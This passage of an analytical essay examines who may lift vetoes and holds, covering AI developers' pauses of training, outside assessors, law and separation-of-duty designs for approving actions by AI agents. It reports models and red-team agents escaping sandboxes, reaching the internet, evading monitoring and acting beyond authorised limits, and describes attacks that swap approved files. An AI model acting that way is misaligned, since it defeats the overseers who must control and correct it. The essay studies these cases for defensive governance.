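| Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Repairs to flaws that its own agents found | Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days |
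| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI still described it as held back on November 18 |

In its announcements, OpenAI presents all these decisions as its own. Its framework gave the final decision to its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated.

OpenAI said it imposed the August holds mainly because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company moved its work into more secure environments. OpenAI assessed some workloads individually before letting them resume, so each approval applied only to a particular job. Other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

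For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025 because it had no such model, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. The halt would therefore last until OpenAI itself wrote the standard for ending it.

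eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026 while its largest run was on hold. Some Astra training already met the stricter requirements the company had set that month, but many other workloads stayed paused. The largest run started on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

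OpenAI itself determined that Astra was dangerous, wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them. An outsider could not have shown that the halt ended too early, because the framework had no finished standard to judge it by. OpenAI may well have handled this responsibly. It learned more about Astra while it improved the safeguards, and restricting the most dangerous features is a sensible alternative to withholding the whole model.

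OpenAI began the September hold after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its new defences. In a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and cut off internet access for training. It said the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

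A test by hostile agents is much better grounds for lifting a hold than a manager's assurance, but OpenAI ran the test and judged the results itself. It resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23, so the public could not question the decision for three weeks. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

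OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can resist its own commercial interest. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, so OpenAI gave up a release planned for October. OpenAI's stated condition for ending the hold is that the model meets the company's own safety standards, but outsiders can't tell from this which test the model has to pass.

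### Reasons to let the developer decide

The clearest advantage of internal control is that it can act faster than an outside regulator who first has to read a report. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, each model has to get permission from this system before it produces output, and a second model that monitors training can order a stop. If the system fails, it blocks every request until it works again.

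The 35-second delay occurs because models can keep using stored permissions for a short time after someone orders a stop. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers about reusing old permissions this way, and OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This is a useful default because a distracted employee would leave the model stopped rather than running. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers.

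A developer also knows more about its models than anyone else, and the evidence changes quickly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced RL training. It acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. An outside inspector would face the same difficulty with less information. A developer that had to wait months for permission to resume might also hesitate to pause.

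These arguments justify the power to stop better than the power to restart. Thirty-five seconds matter when an agent is breaking out of a sandbox, but nobody needs to resume a training run that quickly. The developer's knowledge matters in both cases, though the developer could share much of the evidence with someone who has less to gain from a restart.

Commercial pressure is the main reason to involve such a person. Each day of delay costs the developer money, while an AI executive who lifts a hold too early mostly endangers strangers, unlike a factory worker who removes her own lock too early. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

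OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for public institutions to evaluate models before release, and for government measures and joint action by developers to slow the pace where safety requires it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI later proposed shared thresholds that no developer could pass without showing adequate safeguards, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Anthropic's condition about rivals would matter much less under such a system, because they would have to stop too.

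### What embedded assessors can do

In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organisations can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs.

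Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of the promise. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against the company. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers study how their models work internally. None of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

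Access to employees is limited too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might deter an employee who thinks a manager lifted a hold for bad reasons. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

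Apollo has some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence for claims that come from conversations with staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so.

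Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure still makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they know firsthand how such a collaboration works.

Even full access would not give the assessors a veto. If METR found serious misbehaviour in the largest RL run, it could publish its concerns, which might make restarting the run embarrassing, but OpenAI could still restart it. OpenAI also agreed the scope of each assessment and can decide whether to invite the same organisation again. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, would at least include information on how test results influence release decisions.

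Anthropic says that since version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, its Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer, but the reviewers have no power to hold back the model.

### Whether the accord or the law can keep a hold in place

OpenAI linked its assessment programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored its auditor and ended a pause early would break a public promise to the president, which may seriously deter a firm that wants government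 contracts. But nobody could take the company to court over the accord, because it is voluntary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It does not require an independent audit. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Experts told Fortune that computing alone for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, so a single fine would be a minor expense for a developer of that size.

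The act also lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. California can punish a company for breaking a promise to pause in its framework, but not if the company first deletes the promise and explains why. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold developers to account, which makes it important to know what the frameworks commit them to.

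California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge could in principle order a company to keep a system switched off, and the company could not lift that hold by amending its own policy. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and this one began after OpenAI had resumed training.

The European Union has a more direct power over models on its market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine one that does not comply. This could keep a model off the European market after its developer wanted to resume sales. It would not stop the developer from using the model in its California offices or training the next one.

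## How self-clearing defeats a veto, and designs that prevent it

In most of the seven cases, whoever can lift the veto either placed it or wanted the action to happen. The table shows how each arrangement usually works and leaves out exceptions.

| Case | Proposer | Raiser | Clearer | Who can change the rule | What the veto guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code on GitHub | The developer who asked for the code | A reviewer who requests changes | The same reviewer, or a colleague who dismisses the review | The repository's administrators | Faulty or insecure code |
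| Amazon's cloud outage | The engineer running Kiro | A standing rule that a colleague must approve production changes | A colleague, though the engineer apparently didn't need one | Amazon | Damage to a live service |
| Coding agents that ask permission | The agent, working for its user | A second AI model | Usually the user | The user or the company's administrators | Deletions, leaks and other unwanted actions |
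| Drug alerts | The prescriber | A rule in the hospital's software | Usually the prescriber | The hospital | Harm to the patient |
| Machine locks | Anyone who might start the machine | The worker servicing it | The same worker, or the employer if the worker has left | OSHA | Injury to the worker |
| EU face matches | The organisation that wants to act on a match | The law, and any verifier who refuses | Two verifiers, possibly including one who refused earlier | EU legislators, and national ones for police | Action against the wrong person |
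| AI developers' holds | The developer | The developer's leadership | The same leadership | The developer | Harm to the public from a dangerous model |

### When the raiser should clear

Only the machine lock always protects the person who placed it. In the other rows, a wrong decision mostly hurts other people, so the person who raised the veto needs some other reason to have sole control over it.

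One such claim is a release condition that the raiser writes down when placing the block. Suppose the reviewer of the database deletion writes, "Blocked until someone restores the backup and compares it with the live tables." The reviewer can then lift the block alone with little risk, because anyone can later check that the backup was restored and compared, provided the proof comes from a place the agent can't write to. A reviewer who writes only "no" can later decide that any answer from the agent was good enough.

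Without such a condition, someone else should have a say if a mistake would hurt other people and be hard to undo, especially if the proposer can keep arguing with the raiser.

When a software rule raises the veto, as in a drug alert, a person has to clear it because the rule can't take new facts into account. If the prescriber clears it, the person who proposed the treatment is the only one who makes a decision. Someone else, such as a pharmacist, should clear alerts about drug combinations that are dangerous but sometimes necessary. For an AI developer's hold, the person clearing it would have to belong to a body whose members the company's leadership can't appoint or dismiss.

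### Seven flaws and their remedies

| Flaw | Where it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The raiser lifts the veto alone | GitHub reviewers, EU verifiers and AI developers | The raiser and an independent party clear it together |
| An objection raised and withdrawn counts as a completed review | GitHub, where the objector's later approval may be the only one required | A new approval, bound to the current version, from someone who has read the objection |
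| One party holds two accounts | No case shows a person doing this on purpose, but GitHub had to stop developers from approving code they had asked Copilot to write | Rules that apply to people instead of accounts |
| Roles change, or someone delegates them | Amazon, where Kiro worked with its operator's permissions | Exclusions based on who did what earlier |
| A refused request goes to another reviewer | No recorded incident, though the EU rule seems to allow it | A refusal that follows the request, with an appeal to a separate body |
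| Someone changes the rule | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, and a hospital's higher threshold for alerts | A delay before the new rule applies |
| Silence counts as consent | None of the vetoes, though in the Philadelphia trial's control group an order went ahead if the prescriber ignored the pharmacist's advice | Silence counts as refusal, with a logged override for emergencies |

### Exclusions based on who did what earlier

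A paper form contains its own history because each person who handles it signs it. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, observed that computers typically store a record separately from the history of who changed it. Sandhu proposed storing the relevant history in the record itself, using a notation from *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988).

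In Sandhu's example, a clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. The voucher's record begins as a list of steps and the roles that may perform them. When Tom prepares the voucher, his name replaces the word "clerk" beside that step. If Tom later tries to issue the cheque, the system finds his name in the record and blocks him. He can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared. A supervisor can stand in for an absent clerk, but can't then approve the same voucher.

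A deletion request could carry its history in the same way. The system would record which reviewer blocked the request and would not let that reviewer release it alone.

Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), gave a general rule that a user may perform a step on an item only if the user is authorised for that kind of step and has performed no other step on that item. Simon and Zurko, in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997), call this *object-based* separation and compare it with several other forms. The differences matter a great deal when a reviewer wants to lift their own block.

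Under *static* separation, nobody may belong to both the group that blocks requests and the group that lifts blocks. The reviewer can't lift their own block while they are in the blocking group, but they can if they later move to the lifting group. *Simple dynamic* separation is weaker still, because people may belong to both groups as long as they don't act for both at once. The reviewer could block a request, switch roles and lift the block a minute later. Object-based separation prevents both workarounds, because the reviewer's name stays on the request whatever their current role.

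Simon and Zurko add *history-based* separation, under which people may hold several roles but nobody may perform every step of a task on the same item. This gives an organisation more freedom, but its effect on a veto depends on how the organisation defines the task. If the task consists of proposing, blocking, lifting and carrying out, the rule allows a reviewer to block a request and then lift the block, because that reviewer has not performed every step. To prevent this, the organisation has to define blocking and lifting as a separate task. Adage, the authorisation toolkit that Simon and Zurko describe, had a constraint called "NeverDid" that could let someone lift a block only if they had never blocked that request.

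A company can't get the same effect just by creating more job titles. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr show that standard role-based access control, which grants permissions by role, can't express Nash and Poland's rule. To enforce the rule, the system also needs a record of what each person has done.

Joint clearing also uses this history, but instead of excluding the raiser, it requires the raiser's consent plus that of someone whose name isn't yet on the request. The second consent can also come from software. When a person approves a deferred action in *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for AI agents, the system adds the approval to the facts and evaluates the action again under its rules before deciding whether to release it. This is a real second check only if the rules can still block the action after the person has approved it.

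All these rules depend on knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Simon and Zurko let administrators group a person's accounts, but warn that the system can't guarantee that it has found them all, so administrators have to check by other means. AI agents make this harder, because one engineer can start several agents with separate accounts. Jing (2026) cites an industry analysis on this point in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, and concludes that separation turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another's requests. The simplest solution is probably to count an engineer and all the agents working for that engineer as one party.

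Sandhu anticipated part of this problem in 1990, proposing that preparing, approving and issuing stay in three separate programs and that no single programmer be able to modify all three. This was a response to people who argued that the three steps were unnecessary if programs made the decisions. For AI agents, the same rule would mean that no single party could edit the instructions of both the agent that acts and the agent that reviews it.

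*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that can apply a simple history rule to the documents AI agents read, such as a company's pricing policy. In its optional "governed" mode, agents can't use a new version until someone with the Reviewer role publishes it, and that person can't be the author. The software enforces this rule when it changes a document's status from draft to published, so a modified app can't get around it.

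The ContextNest rule stops proposers from clearing their own work, but it compares the approver only with the author. A Reviewer who rejected a draft could apparently publish it later. ContextNest already keeps approvals in a history that reveals later tampering. If it recorded rejections too, it could also stop a person who rejected a draft from approving it. The store typically identifies people by email address, so someone with two addresses might pass as two people. The proposal's experiments tested how well agents found the right documents and did not test the approval rule.

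### Approvals and refusals that stay with the request

An approval bound to one version can still become outdated. As *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out, the evidence behind it may expire, or the organisation may replace its policy before the action takes place. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires each human approval to name the exact version, the type of decision, the approver's role and the time. Nobody may reuse an approval for a different kind of risk unless a policy explicitly allows it, so a colleague's approval of a formula would not count as permission to send the report that contains it.

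Experiments in Jing's preprint suggest that binding an approval to an action is easy to get slightly wrong. Jing built a system in which one component judges an agent's action and another carries it out. The first version checked only the description of the approved action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace the file. In a test of seven such changes, two deleted a decoy file. After a correction, none ran.

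A later version checked the file again immediately before running it. This raised the number of blocked attacks from 19 to 28 out of 31. The attacks included changes made after approval and misuse of the approval itself. Another version sometimes accepted an approval that the agent had already used. Jing fixed this by making every approval valid only once. Testing revealed these faults, which design reviews had missed.

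The finished system refused six of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%) because two of its parts differed on which folders the agent could change, not because of the approval rules.

Binding could also help when someone withdraws an objection. Nash and Poland suggested that when a change in data invalidates earlier steps, the system should mark those steps as not yet done, so that people have to repeat them. An objection is new information about a request, so it could invalidate earlier approvals in the same way. If Ben reported a security hole in Ana's code on GitHub, Chloe's earlier approval would lapse even though the code had not changed. If Ben later withdrew his objection, that would remove the block but would not count as an approval. Chloe or someone else would still have to approve the code, knowing what he had found.

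A refusal also needs to cover later attempts at the same request. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for designing company agents, requires an agent whose action the system denies to either stop or follow a set path for escalating the request. The agent may not try again through another tool or another agent. Enforcing this means deciding when two requests are the same. Request numbers are a poor guide because a resubmitted request gets a new one. Comparing what the requests would change is safer. A refusal to delete a database would then also cover a maintenance script that would delete it.

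This may catch some revised requests that are now harmless, so the next reviewer should be able to see both the old refusal and what has changed since. That reviewer could record a first opinion before reading the refusal, to avoid being swayed by it as volunteers in the face-matching experiments were by earlier answers.

Deng and colleagues propose that software keep the latest decision in force until evidence from the affected system shows that the software has carried it out. This works well for approvals, because an approved action, such as a bank transfer, eventually takes place. A refusal, such as a decision not to delete a database, is never finished, so it needs a release condition or a review date. The software should also keep each person's decision separately. Otherwise, a new reviewer's approval could count as the latest decision and erase the refusal.

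### Appeals and an institutional veto

If a refusal applies wherever the request is sent, the proposer needs a legitimate way to challenge it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed design for a different kind of veto, which would let universities stop others from using AI research for certain military or surveillance purposes. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication.

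In their example, a committee has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Committee members, other faculty members and outside community representatives can all propose a veto, but it needs five of the committee's eight votes to pass. The committee must publish its decision with reasons. Researchers can appeal to a separate university board that includes outside experts. The board can reverse the decision if it finds a procedural or factual error. Sahoo and colleagues also want law and university policy to protect people from retaliation for using the veto.

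This committee avoids the simplest form of self-clearing, because no single member can place or lift a veto. But the same committee reviews each veto every year, and the example doesn't specify how many votes it takes to keep one. Suppose a veto passed by five votes to three. If lifting it takes five votes, two supporters have to change their minds, but if keeping it takes five, any one supporter can end it by switching sides.

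The proposal's mathematical model is weak evidence that the veto would work. With its default settings, responsibility is about 13% enforceable when it passes through six parties. The model sets this figure to 100% when a binding veto exists, so it assumes the benefit it illustrates. The comparison with research ethics boards is more persuasive, because those boards can already stop studies of human subjects. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the boards vary in quality and that their institutions sometimes capture them.

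### Changed rules and unanswered requests

Changing a rule can lift every veto that depends on it. A delay would give other people time to notice and object. A company could delay any change that loosens a rule by 14 days and apply any change that tightens one immediately. Existing blocks would stay under the old rule, so nobody could release a blocked request by rewriting the policy. None of the seven cases includes such a delay. California's 30-day deadline for disclosing changes to an AI developer's safety framework doesn't delay the changes themselves.

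ContextNest publishes new documents automatically by default, and a team can switch to its governed mode with one line in a configuration file. Sulpovar and colleagues present this as a convenience for growing teams. Switching back would presumably be just as easy, so an author who can edit that line could turn governed mode off, publish a document and turn it on again. Jing's system keeps its policy file where the agent can't change it, but an administrator still could.

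Silence can also lift a veto if the rules treat it as agreement. In Sahoo and colleagues' procedure for research grants, the committee has 30 days to decide, and if it doesn't, the grant can go ahead. This prevents a slow committee from blocking research indefinitely, but anyone who wants the grant only has to delay the decision, perhaps by keeping enough members away from a meeting.

Jing's system instead denies any request that a person doesn't answer in time, and records that no individual made the decision. Denial by default is safer for a deletion, but not for an urgent prescription, as the four delayed treatments in Philadelphia showed. An unanswered request should therefore stay blocked and move automatically to a named deputy, with a shorter time limit if waiting could also cause harm.

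### The deletion request under three designs

Suppose the company in the opening example is moving its service to a new database, and the agent wants to delete the old one. A backup exists, as the agent claims, but it is three weeks old, and the service still saves some orders in the old database. The reviewer blocks the request and gives "no tested backup" as the reason.

If the reviewer who raised the block also decides when to clear it, the agent tells them that a backup exists. The reviewer believes the agent and releases the request. The company loses three weeks of orders, but the log shows a block, an answer and an authorised release.

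If only an independent party can clear the block, the reviewer's change of mind has no effect. The system sends the request, the objection and the agent's reply to a database engineer on another team. The engineer opens the backup, sees its date and leaves the block in place.

If the reviewer and the engineer must both agree to lift the block, each records a decision before seeing the other's. The reviewer votes to lift it and the engineer refuses, so the database survives here too. But requiring both is better than leaving the decision to the engineer if the reviewer knows something the engineer doesn't. Suppose a lawyer has told the reviewer that the company must keep the original database for a court case, and the reviewer wrote only "do not delete". An engineer who finds a fresh, working backup might see no reason to keep the block.

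| Situation | Raiser clears | Independent engineer clears | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is old, and the reviewer believes the agent | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Only the reviewer knows about the court case | Kept | Deleted | Kept |
| The deletion is safe, but the reviewer is on leave | Kept until the reviewer returns | Deleted | Kept until the reviewer returns |

Requiring both protects the database in the first two situations, but delays a harmless deletion in the third. A company that can't accept such delays could let the engineer decide alone, but require full reasons from the reviewer and notify them before the release. The reviewer could then mention the court case, and a reviewer on leave would not hold up the deletion.

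### What stricter clearing costs

Absent colleagues are the most ordinary problem. Nash and Poland describe offices where only one person authorised for a certain step is present during lunch. If the rules don't let that person continue, people will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. The log then shows two names for a decision one person made, which is worse than accurately recording that one person made it.

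Sandhu describes three ways to continue when the only person available has already done an earlier step. Staff can cancel the voucher and start again, have someone else redo the latest step, or leave the work as it is and put another person's name on it. The third would be risky for a veto, because a colleague could take over the reviewer's objection on paper and leave the reviewer free to lift it. Two people would then have signed, but only one would have considered whether the deletion was safe.

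A list of deputies is a better solution. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, the RGL250, that banks used to authorise payment messages. It recognised up to twelve officers in two teams. Each day a manager activated one or two officers from each team, and every payment had to be authorised by one active officer from each. With two active officers per team, one could go to lunch without stopping payments. The daily selection also made it harder for two officers to plan a fraud together. A company could choose its clearers the same way, with one team of reviewers and another of people who can join them in lifting a block.

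A small team may not have enough people for this. According to Simon and Zurko, even the RGL250's documentation suggested that small companies could let the same people act as managers and authorising officers. If two people run a company and one blocks a deletion the other proposed, no independent colleague is left. They could ask an outside contractor, or wait a day before acting on a change of mind. If neither is practical, they should at least record that one person lifted the block, and not tell customers that two people review every deletion.

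Emergencies require a way to act without the second person's approval. NIST's audited override already provides one, and a company could add a time limit and have someone else review each use the next day. But later review only helps if the action is reversible, such as restarting a server at night. It can't restore a deleted database. Overrides should therefore cover actions that stop harm or can be undone, and permanent deletions should wait for the second person's approval.

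The review also depends on a complete log. When eight programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, about 31% of the records disappeared without warning. A fix eliminated the loss, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

Deadlock is the main danger when the proposer and the reviewer must both agree. A reviewer might refuse to release a safe request out of stubbornness, or to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. Requiring written reasons, setting a deadline and allowing an appeal limits how long one person can obstruct the work. The appeal should go to someone who doesn't manage the reviewer and doesn't need the action to go ahead, because otherwise it is just another way for the proposer to get around the veto.

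Obstruction can also come from outside. Sahoo and colleagues discuss the risk that a government could take over a veto committee and use it to suppress inconvenient research. They point to safeguards such as narrow triggers, public reasons and appeals, and argue that an imperfect veto is better than unchecked military use. That comparison is incomplete because a captured veto could do harm that wouldn't occur if there were no veto.

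The least visible drawback is that reviewers may object less. A reviewer who knows that a block can't be undone without a meeting may approve a doubtful request, or leave a comment instead of blocking it. In the invented example with two independent clearers, requiring both to agree reduced the share of harmful requests that pass from 46% to about 17%. That gain would vanish if the reviewer responded by blocking only about 59% of harmful requests instead of 90%. None of the seven cases measured whether reviewers respond this way, but Simon and Zurko warn that people look for ways around burdensome security procedures.

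A company could make objecting easier by offering a short hold as well as a full veto. A hold would stop a request for an hour while the reviewer asked a question. The reviewer could withdraw the hold freely, but withdrawing it would not count as approval. The reviewer could also cancel a full veto placed by mistake, as long as the proposer hadn't yet replied. After that, lifting the veto would require a second person.

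*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted faults. A company could run the planted-fault tests before and after it makes vetoes harder to lift. If reviewers object to fewer of the faults afterwards, the new rule has probably made them reluctant to object.
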